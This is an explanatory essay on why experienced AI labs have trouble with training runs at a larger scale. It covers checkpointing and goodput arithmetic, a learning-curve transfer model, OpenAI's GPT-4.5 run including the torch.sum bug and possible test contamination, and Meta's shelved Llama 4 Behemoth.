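# Why experienced AI labs struggle with training runs at a new scale

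## Large training runs and what it means for experience to carry over

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage in building a large language model. A company collects trillions of words of text, sets up a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks to adjust them until the network predicts the text well. Later stages train the resulting model further. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model is rewarded for good answers or completed tasks.

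Larger training runs have generally produced better models, so a company that succeeds at one size usually tries a bigger one. Some of the most experienced companies have then run into serious difficulty, most publicly OpenAI with GPT-4.5 and Meta with Llama 4 Behemoth. Experience at one scale may therefore count for little at the next, but "experience", "scale" and "difficulty" can each mean several things, and the evidence differs for each meaning.

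### How a run works

Beam, a model that the company Reflection AI described in November 2026, is a convenient example because its engineers wrote about the training run in unusual detail. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they started with 245 billion raw web pages, plus code and scientific documents. Filtering left 13.7 trillion distinct tokens (words or pieces of words), and they repeated some of these to train the model on 23.8 trillion in total. Beam has a mixture-of-experts design, meaning that each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". The model uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token.

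Training repeats one short operation, called a step. The 6,144 graphics processors (GPUs) divide a batch of about 50 million tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the software calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the errors. The GPUs combine these corrections, called gradients, and apply them before starting the next step. Engineers call the average error the loss and plot it as a curve, which should fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The published figures imply that Beam took roughly 470,000 steps of about three seconds each.

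In this arrangement, called synchronous training, every chip must finish a step before any can start the next, so trouble on a single server can slow or stop the whole job. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) notes this problem for Meta's newest cluster. To recover, a stopped run restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Beam's checkpoints took up 7.7 terabytes each because they held the optimizer's running records as well as the model. The software saved one every 250 steps, or about every 13 minutes. After a failure, the software replaces the bad server, all the chips reload the last checkpoint, and the run repeats the steps it had done since.

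Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in each crash but increases the time training spends paused. In a post for PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, Meta's engineers calculate the total loss by multiplying the number of failures by half the interval between checkpoints, then adding the time that saves block training. With F failures a day, an interval of I seconds and a pause of s seconds per save, the daily loss in seconds is F × I/2 + (86,400/I) × s, which is smallest when I = √(2 × 86,400 × s/F). For the post's hypothetical case of three failures a day and a 15-second pause, the best interval is about 15 minutes, and about 3% of the day is lost. More frequent failures or longer pauses increase this minimum loss.

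People monitor large training runs and step in when they fail. Reflection AI always had two engineers on call, in 24-hour shifts with a handover meeting between them. They got alerts when the loss or the gradients jumped, and they recorded each failure and its fix in a shared logbook that later shifts could search. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a set of teaching slides from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, calls a run something "you babysit for weeks". Software can do some of this work. One Friday night in May 2026, an Argonne job stopped producing output after step 37, with no error message. After half an hour, a watchdog program killed the job, replaced a server without confirming that it was at fault, and relaunched the job with nobody present. Experience of this kind is partly what people know and partly what has been written into code, and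 there is no reason to expect the two to carry over equally well.

### Measuring how smoothly a run goes

Effective training time, which some companies call goodput, is the share of elapsed time in which the run makes progress. Definitions differ slightly. Reflection AI counts only steps that remain in the final training history, so work wiped out by a crash counts as lost. By that measure, Beam's 21.9-day run reached 77.0%. Counting as lost the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else lowers the figure. Counting the slow period after each restart as productive raises it, since the chips typically needed 50 minutes to get back to 95% of full speed.

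Effective training time depends on both how often a run fails and how quickly staff restart it. GPU-hours between interruptions measures only how often it fails, and is calculated as the number of GPUs times the hours run, divided by the number of interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every three hours. That works out to about 51,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, compared with about 29,000 for Beam's run. Beam went longer between recoveries, with 103 in total or about one every five hours, because it had far fewer GPUs that could fail.

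Lee and colleagues give a figure of about 47,000 for Muse Wonder, a 2026 family of models. These comparisons are rough because not all companies count interruptions the same way. The figures also depend on more than the training team's skill. Reflection AI found that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its own software, and focused on reducing the losses from each one.

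### The learning curve and the transfer share

The standard description of learning by doing is a curve that came out of aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s and that economists have since fitted to many other industries:

cost of the nth unit = c₁ × n^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is zero, the cost stays the same. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The second unit is then 20% cheaper than the first, but the next 20% cut takes two more units, and the one after that takes four more.

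Beam's run shows something similar within a single scale. The engineers relaunched the job with all their accumulated fixes for the last fifth of the steps, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Some of that gain probably comes from the 1.7 days of other use that seem to have lowered the earlier figure, and the later stretch lasted only 3.4 days. Still, the same engineers clearly got better at running the job on the same machines.

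The formula assumes that the units are alike, and a run on ten times as many chips may be less like the next unit of an old product than like the first unit of a new one. A transfer share, t, allows for the cases in between. It is the fraction of past experience that still counts, from 0 (a full reset) to 1 (full carry-over). A firm with E units of experience then starts the next scale at

c₁ × (1 + tE)^(−b)

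where c₁ is now what a complete beginner would pay at the new scale. Take E = 63, so that with full carry-over the firm's next unit is its 64th, six doublings from the first. With b at 0.32 it pays 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, about 0.26 of the beginner's cost. If only a tenth of the experience counts it pays 0.53, and if none does it pays the same as the beginner.

| Past experience (E) | t = 1 | t = 0.1 | t = 0 |
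|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 7 units | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 63 units | 0.26 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, a firm that loses nine-tenths of what it knew still keeps almost two-thirds of its cost advantage, because the early units of experience account for most of the cost reduction. So engineers can truthfully report that nearly everything was new at the larger scale while their company remains well ahead of any newcomer.

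A second consequence, more important for reading the public record, is that trouble at a new scale is not in itself evidence of a low t, because c₁ can rise too. If the larger run would give a beginner four times as much trouble as the smaller one did, a firm with 63 units of experience and perfect carry-over would have about as much trouble as a beginner had at the old scale, and would look as if it had forgotten everything. Telling the two explanations apart requires a newcomer attempting the same larger run, and newcomers at the largest scale are rare.

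It is also unclear what should count as a "unit". If a unit is a full-sized run, a company that finishes one a year needs 63 years to reach the bottom row of the table, and even perfect carry-over from one past run saves only 20%. If a unit is a failure diagnosed and fixed, the Beam team passed 63 within a month. The answer probably differs between skills, since staff get one lesson per run in choosing a model design but several a day in recovering from crashes.

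Nobody appears to have measured t for AI training. That would require one company's cost records from before and after a jump in scale, which companies do not normally publish. The available evidence is testimony about which lessons carry over. Foreman's slides list some that hold across machines and models, such as keeping spare servers ready and checking after every software update that a short test run gives exactly the same numbers as before. Engineers must work out others again for each configuration, including the settings for communication between chips and the stability of the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. If that division is roughly right, t lies between the extremes, and using a single value for a whole company is a simplification.

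### Three changes that go by the name of scale

When a company "scales up", it may add chips, move to a new generation of chips, or change the model's design. Often it does all three together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which change caused a problem.

Adding chips raises the failure rate even if each chip is as reliable as before. By Foreman's calculation, if one server fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 servers will see about 44 failures a day. Extra chips also expose delays too small to notice in a smaller job. Reflection AI's usual method of gathering statistics from every chip took about 15 seconds at 6,000 GPUs, several times the length of a training step, so the engineers had to build a replacement.

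A new generation of chips can cause problems even if the cluster stays the same size. Drivers and compilers may not fully support the chips yet, and engineers are not yet familiar with their typical faults. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with "early-life" hardware, describes frequent disruptions to jobs on such chips and estimates that a six-hour recovery on 2,048 chips adds up to more than 12,000 idle chip-hours.

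A new model design can fail even when the hardware works properly. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a router decides which experts handle each token, and it can become unstable or send too many tokens to a few experts. A team that has trained only simpler designs has no experience with routers.

These problems can occur without a giant cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) summarises the developers' account of training Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters, on only 60 servers of Nvidia's then-new B200 chips. Missing software support for the B200 caused compilation failures. Throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per chip, when the team went from 16 servers to 60. A mismatch of number formats in the router also slowed training, and fixing it made the run 13.7% faster. An outsider who heard only that the team had "problems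 scaling" could not have known which of these problems was meant.

Sometimes the changes happen separately. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) reports that Behemoth ran on 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Llama 3 on 16,000. A new generation of chips therefore cannot explain whatever went wrong with Behemoth. Companies can also separate the changes on purpose. Before accepting a move to another cluster, Reflection AI retrained a series of small models on it and checked that their loss had not changed.

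### Three kinds of disappointment

Argonne's team trained a model of 2 billion parameters for more than 154,000 steps without a collapse. At 80 billion parameters, the run collapsed within 14 steps under each of three optimizers, and very little in the smaller run could have warned them. The longest-lived attempt used about 6,100 server-hours. The gradients became infinite one step before the loss looked unusual. Foreman traces the failure to the limits of a 16-bit number format at that model's width rather than to badly chosen settings, and says the fix is a longer, gentler start and a cap on the size of the gradients.

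In other cases the run finishes and the loss curve looks healthy, but the model is weak compared with rival models or the developer's own forecast. Reflection AI made such a forecast for Beam by fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of its smaller models, and Beam matched it. When a model falls short of its forecast, there is a problem with the data, the design or the forecast itself, and skill at keeping a cluster running does not help much with any of those.

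A model can also be good but too expensive to sell. The computing cost of each answer depends heavily on how many parameters are active per token, which the developer fixes before training begins. Critics of GPT-4.5 complained about its price, among other things. A company with such a model has misjudged its market or its costs, though its engineers may have done everything right.

Delays for safety or security are not evidence of technical struggle. For example, Anthropic decided to move the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, not because of any specific incident, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

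### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

Papers and technical reports by engineers who worked on a run deserve the most weight, since they give figures together with the conditions that produced them. But they are biased towards success, because companies mostly write up runs that worked, and they mix measurements with calculations. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) calculated an effective training time of 44% for a synchronous run of that size. They assumed a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute stall after each, which leaves 8 productive minutes in 18. The inputs come from real clusters, but the engineers could not repeat their recovery tests often enough to average out the noise.

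On-record interviews come next. The speakers were there and are named, but they talk from memory, usually without figures, and have their employer's reputation to protect. Press leaks rank lower. They are sometimes the only source on a run that a company won't discuss publicly, but an anonymous employee may have seen only part of it, and "the model disappointed" could mean any of the three things above. Analysts' reconstructions, which infer a run's size and cost from chip purchases, building work and industry talk, rank lowest, even though they are often the most detailed accounts available. Many of them draw on the same leaks, so a reconstruction that agrees with a leak may not be independent evidence.

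## OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion, on 27 February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. In the accompanying system card, a safety document, OpenAI (2025) called it "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet". Most public first-hand information about the training comes from a recorded discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, in which chief executive Sam Altman questioned three people who had worked on the model. Alex Paino led the machine-learning side of pre-training, Amin Tootoonchian was chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam worked on data efficiency and algorithms.

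OpenAI's staff spoke frankly about what had gone wrong but gave few numbers. They did not say how many interruptions the run had or how much of the training time was effective, so nobody outside the company can compare GPT-4.5 with Llama 3 or Beam on those measures. The discussion is also the company's own account of a model that had received a mixed response six weeks earlier.

### Two years from plan to model

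The project began around the time of GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI was expecting a large new cluster, and its engineers set out to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the recording with quotations. The target makes more sense as a statement about computing, since smartness can't be measured in multiples. By OpenAI's convention, each whole number in a GPT name stands for roughly a hundredfold increase in computing. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, so a single tenfold increase over GPT-4 is half a step, which gives the name GPT-4.5.

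The engineers prepared for about a year before the run, which would put the start of training around spring 2024. They carried out several very large "de-risking" runs as rehearsals for the main one. A change that helps a small model may help a larger one less, or not at all, so much of this work was checking that the benefits of proposed changes persisted as the models grew. Paino said it was still a surprise how differently the parts of the design scaled.

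Six to nine months before launch, the machine-learning and systems staff also began designing the model and its infrastructure together, more closely than on earlier projects. Tootoonchian reasoned that a big run has no fixed bottleneck. If the network between chips is slow, designers can change the model so that it sends less data and does more arithmetic. If memory is short, they can make a different trade-off. These changes only work if somebody raises the problem before the design is final.

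The software that had trained GPT-4 could not have trained GPT-4.5, according to Tootoonchian. No single cluster available to OpenAI had enough chips, so the company had to spread the run over more than one and change what Tootoonchian called "state management". The state of a run is what a checkpoint has to save. Within one cluster, the chips can store and exchange it over a fast local network. Links between clusters are usually slower, and if the clusters train in step, a fault in one delays the others. OpenAI has not described its new scheme in detail, but it had to redo this part of the GPT-4 engineering because the run was bigger, even though its staff had experience operating the old version.

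GPT-4.5 was trained on at most 100,000 GPUs, and probably fewer. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Some summaries of the discussion say GPT-4.5 used 100,000, but that number has no good support. The model's parameter count is equally uncertain. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that outside experts guessed 4 or 5 trillion, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

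The engineers started the run knowing that it still had problems. "We almost always go into a launch with a lot of unresolved issues," one of them said. Waiting would have left a very expensive cluster idle while they looked for problems, some of which would appear only once the full run was under way. They tried to fix what they could without delaying the start unreasonably, and to leave themselves room to deal with the rest.

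The early part of the run was the worst. The number and variety of failures went up with the size of the cluster, and the hardware was new. Tootoonchian said that failure rates are "quite significant earlier in the run", while engineers are still learning how a new generation of equipment fails, and that they drop a good deal once engineers have found and removed the main causes. A company that plans for the long-run failure rate will therefore have too little slack in the first weeks, when the cluster is available for much less of the time.

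Everyone could see the slow progress on an internal status page that showed the estimated completion date. Tootoonchian recalled that at one point the run looked likely to take about two years. Then the engineers resolved several problems, performance jumped, and the estimate shrank to "something tangible". Some changes they made to the model's training along the way also helped more than they had expected. Tootoonchian remembered the whole team's mood changing at that point. Beam's engineers had a similar experience when they relaunched with all their fixes in place, though the stakes were higher at OpenAI, where a two-year run would have made the project pointless.

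Much of the daily work was watching training curves. Altman asked how often a run looks really bad and then turns out to be fine, and was told about half the time, "maybe because we're a paranoid bunch". Tootoonchian compared this work to reading tea leaves. A jump in the loss may come from noise, a failing chip or a flaw in the training method, and each calls for a different response. Ignoring a real problem can waste far more of the cluster's time than stopping for a false alarm. Teams get better at these judgements mainly by seeing many curves, but at a new scale nobody has yet seen what a healthy one looks like.

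OpenAI completed the run, but Tootoonchian said the system used for GPT-4.5 had been at the edge of what the staff could keep up with. Another tenfold increase would first require better fault tolerance, built jointly with the model, so that people no longer had to work so hard to keep the run going. Tootoonchian also wanted the network to route around its own faults without exposing them to the training software. The engineers had known about some of these needs before GPT-4.5 and had put them off, which they could not do again.

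### The torch.sum bug

One fault from the run, now well known among engineers, came from torch.sum, a function in the PyTorch library that adds up a list of numbers.

For some time the job had been crashing about once every hundred or thousand steps. Tootoonchian said that crashes this rare are easy to dismiss. The software can reload the last checkpoint and continue, and on a large new cluster a hardware fault is always a plausible explanation. The engineers kept looking for the cause anyway, as a matter of discipline.

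The OpenAI team had several open problems with different symptoms, and reasonably assumed that the causes were different too. At one stage they voted on which explanation was most likely, and a bug in PyTorch's summation function got the fewest votes.

Then an engineer reading the code noticed a branch that most PyTorch users would never reach, but that OpenAI's run did. OpenAI used its own programs, written in a GPU programming language called Triton, for the operations that took up most of the computing time. In a few unusual cases where speed hardly mattered, the software fell back on PyTorch's standard functions, including torch.sum. The engineers corrected the faulty line, hoping to fix at least some of the problems, and all the outstanding bugs with seemingly separate symptoms disappeared.

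The vote was reasonable. Many programs use PyTorch's basic functions every day, so someone would normally have found an error in one of them long before, although even millions of users test only the code paths they use. OpenAI's own code was newer and had far fewer users, and the hardware was known to be unreliable. The engineers had also built tools to distinguish hardware faults, corrupted data, errors in the training method and "races", which are bugs that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. All of these were more reasonable guesses than a bug in addition.

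The search was also slow because the crashes were rare. If a bug causes a crash once in 1,000 steps on average, a run has about a 37% chance of going 1,000 steps without crashing even after a repair that did nothing. To bring that chance below 5%, the engineers would have to watch about 3,000 clean steps, and they might have to repeat the wait for each suspected cause. A smaller test job might not help. If the chance of hitting the bad branch rises in proportion to the number of chips, a test on a hundredth of the cluster would crash only once in 100,000 steps, and would probably end before it crashed. This could be one reason why the rehearsals did not expose the bug, although OpenAI has not said so.

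The differing symptoms misled people most. Even a simple sum can crash a program if the code reads from the wrong place in memory, and the symptoms depend on what is stored there. An engineer who sees one kind of crash on Monday and another on Thursday will naturally open two investigations, each with half the evidence.

It is hard to say how much experience with GPT-4 helped here. It would have given the engineers no particular reason to suspect torch.sum, and perhaps some reason to trust it. The useful things they carried over were their diagnostic tools and their unwillingness to leave a crash unexplained, both of which apply at any scale. The specific lesson was easy to pass on because it came down to one line of code.

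### What the press had reported about Orion

Months before the release, anonymous employees had given reporters a gloomier picture. In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion was better than earlier models, but that the gain was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It was stronger at language tasks but might be no better at coding. According to Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit*, Bloomberg reported much the same, adding that Google's next Gemini model was also falling short of internal hopes and that the release date of a large Anthropic model had become uncertain. If several experienced companies had disappointing results at around the same time, a shared cause is more likely than a loss of skill at OpenAI alone.

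The most detailed account is Seetharaman (2024), *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 20 December. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes it at length. According to the article, OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months and costing around half a billion dollars in computing. New problems came up each time, and the results were worse than the researchers had hoped. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected to see the model around the middle of 2024. More than two dozen senior or long-serving people had left OpenAI during the year, including the chief scientist and the chief technology officer.

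The engineers later described large rehearsals followed by one long run, which does not clearly match the newspaper's report of two runs. One of those two may have been a rehearsal that looked like a full attempt to people further from the work, or OpenAI may have abandoned an attempt that it preferred not to discuss. The published evidence does not settle which. If it was an abandoned attempt, OpenAI spent about half a billion dollars and got only lessons from it, rather than paying for a planned part of a careful run.

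The leaks about a shortage of data have held up well. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI's researchers had concluded that the public internet did not contain enough varied, high-quality data, and that the company was paying software engineers and mathematicians to write new material and explain their reasoning. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens, and more than five thousand years to match the estimated 13 trillion that GPT-4 had learned from, so the new material could only be a supplement. Four months later, OpenAI's staff said on the record that computing power no longer limited the best models they could make, and that with GPT-4.5 data had become the tighter constraint in some areas. Up to GPT-4, the company's research had concentrated on getting more out of scarce computing, so its experience was still useful but addressed a problem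 that had become less important.

Two former employees told Fortune that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5, and Kahn (2025), in *The $19.6 billion pivot*, noted that earlier press reports had said so too. This fits badly with the naming convention, under which a model trained with ten times the computing would have been called GPT-4.5 from the start. But the engineers explained the convention only after the release, when it was also a convenient answer to critics. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives would decide whether a model deserved the name GPT-5 largely on gut feeling. Perhaps the engineers planned a tenfold increase in computing while executives hoped the result would feel like more, in which case the former employees and the engineers could both be right.

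OpenAI had an earlier disappointment between GPT-4 and Orion. By the middle of 2023, it had scrapped the launch of Arrakis, a model intended to run ChatGPT more cheaply, according to Victor and Holmes in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*. Arrakis shows that a company can fail soon after a great success even when it isn't trying to build its largest model ever.

### The held-out code

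Engineers check whether a model is improving by measuring its loss, or an equivalent quantity called perplexity, on held-out text, which the model has never seen. Both are lower when the model predicts the text better. Unseen text is hard to find for a company that trains on most of the public internet, so OpenAI used its own internal code, all kept in one large repository called a monorepo. In the April 2025 discussion, the engineers called this code "a very good held out" set because they knew it was not public. They joked that a model is its monorepo loss, and said that after many models the code was "still the best thing".

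Three months later, *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an article mostly about Meta from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a different account. It reported that OpenAI had seen promising signs of generalisation while scaling up its GPT-4.5 experiments. Partway through, staff realised that people had pasted parts of the monorepo directly from public sources, and that the model was reciting those passages from its training data.

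Even a small overlap of this kind can distort the results. If 5% of the held-out code is public, and a larger model memorises it so well that its loss on that part falls by 0.6, the average loss over the whole set drops by 0.03 although the model understands nothing new. That could decide the choice between designs whose losses differ by a few hundredths. It would also favour the wrong designs, because larger models generally memorise more, and some changes to the training method also increase memorisation. The engineers warned in the discussion that improving a model's memory will make it seem smarter if the test resembles the training data.

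The SemiAnalysis claim is harder to assess because the article names no source for it and gives no figures. The article also places the discovery both during "training experiments" and "mid-run", which leaves the timing unclear. The timing matters because a flaw in a set of experiments is much less serious than one that surfaces during the main run. Still, the claim is plausible, since programmers copy public code all the time and it would be surprising if a large company's code store contained none of it.

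The two accounts can be reconciled if OpenAI found the copied passages during the project. It could then have removed them and gone on using the rest, and by April 2025 the cleaned set might well have been the best test available, even if it was imperfect. The engineers' statements are incompatible with a serious overlap that remained when they spoke. For now, the episode is best treated as a plausible, unconfirmed report of a mistake that OpenAI probably caught. If it is true, experience could also have worked against the staff, because few people would think to check a test that had served well for years.

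### Whether the run failed

OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 and released it. Although writers often cite the run as a failure, it did not fail in the way that Argonne's 80-billion-parameter model did.

GPT-4.5's developers said that its loss on held-out text had again followed the prediction from smaller models. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, likewise told the newsletter Big Technology at the launch that GPT-4.5 "really is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". OpenAI has published neither the forecast nor the final loss, and if the held-out text included the monorepo, the doubt about copied code applies to this claim too. But Chen and the developers would know, and the press reports don't contradict them. The disappointed employees were talking about what the model could do, which is a separate matter from how well it predicted text.

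A scaling law predicts a model's loss, and the hope is that a lower loss will bring greater intelligence, but the link between the two is loose. The engineers half-jokingly called it magical. In GPT-4.5 they saw more common sense and a better grasp of nuance, including unexpected abilities. Altman said that people liked the model much more than the company had expected. According to Chen, users preferred it to the older GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday questions and almost 70% for professional work.

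The test scores show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that the model scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that it solved 38% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 30.7% for GPT-4o. That gain of seven points is modest for a much larger model. OpenAI's deep research system, which works through a task in many steps, scored 61% on the same test.

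That last comparison points to bad luck, or perhaps bad timing. During the run, OpenAI had developed "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was not one of them, and early users found it weaker at mathematics, coding and logic than OpenAI's earlier releases o1 and o3-mini, and than R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's own technical paper at first said that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", Kahn noted, but the company deleted the line within hours. GPT-4.5 met the expectations of 2023, when it was planned, but it came out in 2025. Any long run risks producing a model that is outdated by its release, however well the engineers do their work.

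GPT-4.5's high price also counted against it. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 to 30 times as much as for GPT-4o. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* points out that it performed worse on some tests than o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper. In his launch post, quoted in thezvi's *On GPT-4.5*, Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and admitted that the company was out of GPUs. At first only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it. OpenAI said from the start that it might not keep selling access to developers in the long term, and about six weeks later it announced that it would withdraw that access.

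GPT-4.5's size also made it hard to develop further. The obvious next step was to give it the reasoning training that smaller models had received. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that this would have taken too much time or too much computing power for experiments. OpenAI instead focused on later-stage training on a smaller scale, and released GPT-5 that August with less total training compute than GPT-4.5.

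The training run struggled, but it did not fail. The engineers had a system at its limits, an early completion estimate of about two years and a bug whose crashes were rare enough to be easy to dismiss, yet they still achieved roughly the loss they had forecast. The commercial result was poor, but the decisions behind it, about how large to make the model and whether to wait for reasoning training, were mostly strategic and had little to do with keeping a cluster running. A critic could reasonably answer that choosing the right thing to train is a lab's most important skill. That would make OpenAI's experience look less valuable, but the torch.sum bug and the failing hardware would not be evidence for this criticism.

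### "Five to ten people"

In the discussion, Altman said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. He then asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 with everything the company now knew. Paino thought five to ten people could do it.

Taken at face value, this is a striking sign of learning, because a run that had stretched the company only a few years earlier had become a job for one small group. Ordinary practice can hardly account for a reduction of this size. OpenAI did not say in the discussion how many people GPT-4 had needed, but if it was 200, getting down to ten is a twentyfold reduction. If each doubling of experience cut the number of people needed by 20%, that would take more than thirteen doublings, or about 11,000 runs, far more than OpenAI had done. Most of the reduction must have come from software that the small group would inherit, from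 better hardware, and from already knowing which design works.

The estimate makes a small group look more capable than it would be on its own, because the five to ten people would be using tools that hundreds of colleagues had built, many of them for GPT-4.5, on clusters that other people maintained. It doesn't show that any ten capable engineers could train a GPT-4 from nothing. Paino was also speaking in conversation, and he was estimating the staff a run would need rather than reporting a run that such a team had carried out.

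More importantly, the statement shows only that work at a larger scale makes a smaller run easy, which few people would doubt. The transfer share concerns the move to a larger scale, and measures how much of what OpenAI learned from GPT-4 was still useful when it began GPT-4.5. The hundreds of people who worked on GPT-4.5 are better evidence of this, but without a newcomer's attempt at the same run for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether so many were needed because earlier experience no longer applied or because the task was harder.

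## Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 commercially, but Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta had good reason for confidence when it started. Its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, came out in July 2024, and the Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 4* (2025) calls it the first freely downloadable model to compete with GPT-4. Less than nine months after that release, Meta previewed Behemoth, which had almost five times as many parameters.

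### What Meta announced

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and said that a larger one, Behemoth, was "still training". According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts and nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for each token. Meta trained it on 32,000 GPUs, using more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, over twice as many as for Llama 3. Each GPU performed 390 trillion operations a second in FP8, an 8-bit number format.

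The size of the step from Llama 3 to Behemoth depends on the measure. Behemoth used twice as many chips and had far more parameters in total, but fewer active ones. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a 2026 post by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, gives the usual formula for training computation, 6 × active parameters × tokens. Each active parameter takes two operations per token to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. The formula gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations for Behemoth and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Behemoth therefore needed only about 1.4 times as much computation, whereas OpenAI had aimed for a tenfold increase with GPT-4.5. At the speed Meta reported, 32,000 GPUs would complete Behemoth's training in about 48 days.

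Behemoth's main purpose was to help train the smaller models through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the text itself and also learns to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to each possible next token. Meta used Behemoth this way during Maverick's pre-training, before Behemoth was finished.

Meta said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. R&D World quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as calling it "already the highest-performing base model in the world". The comparison left out Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Interconnects judged clearly better. Meta's benchmark results for the released models were also disputed. The company had advertised a leaderboard score from a version of Maverick that it did not release. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of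 mixed quality, blames bugs* reported that Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

### Delay and abandonment

Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April 2025, at its first AI developer conference, but moved its internal target to June and then to the autumn or later. The Wall Street Journal revealed these dates in May, and *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (Babu, 2025) summarised the story for Reuters. Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some staff doubted that it improved on earlier versions enough to justify a release. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) adds that senior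 executives blamed the Llama 4 team. Meta had never publicly promised a date, and did not comment.

In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of weak internal results, and that testing stopped when Meta set up a new Superintelligence Lab, according to a summary in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. A Meta spokesperson said only that the company would keep releasing leading open models and had not released everything it had developed in the past. By August, the lab's head, Alexandr Wang, and his team had abandoned Behemoth and started a new model from scratch, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

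If these reports are right, Meta finished Behemoth without a collapse in training, but the model disappointed the people who had ordered it. Pre-training may have been largely over by April, because Meta's post already describes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. In that case, the engineers who could not improve the model in May were probably working on the later stages.

Meta's decision to hold Behemoth back does not prove that it was worse than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 even though it had disappointed some staff, and Meta could have done the same with Behemoth. Wang's team also had a mandate to start again, so it had less reason than its predecessors to rescue an old model.

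### Whether the cluster was to blame

Behemoth used twice as many chips as Llama 3, so it might have been expected to suffer from hardware failures. The best evidence on this comes from Salpekar and colleagues, whose estimates for 100,000 GPUs came up earlier. They report that a real Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs achieved 95–97% effective training time, though their discussion of reliability does not mention Behemoth.

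The job was probably Behemoth. The number of GPUs matches Meta's announcement. The paper also describes a hardware fault that engineers traced to 32 neighbouring parameters in a single expert, in a model with 2 trillion parameters. Behemoth is the only model of that size and design that Meta had announced for a cluster of that size. The duration is also plausible. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, with eight GPUs in each server, the job would have stopped about nine times a day, so the 678 interruptions listed in the paper would have taken about 74 days. That is longer than the 48-day minimum, as expected if the run had pauses or used more than 30 trillion tokens. But the paper calls it a "recurring" job, so the figures may cover more than one run, and the identification remains an inference.

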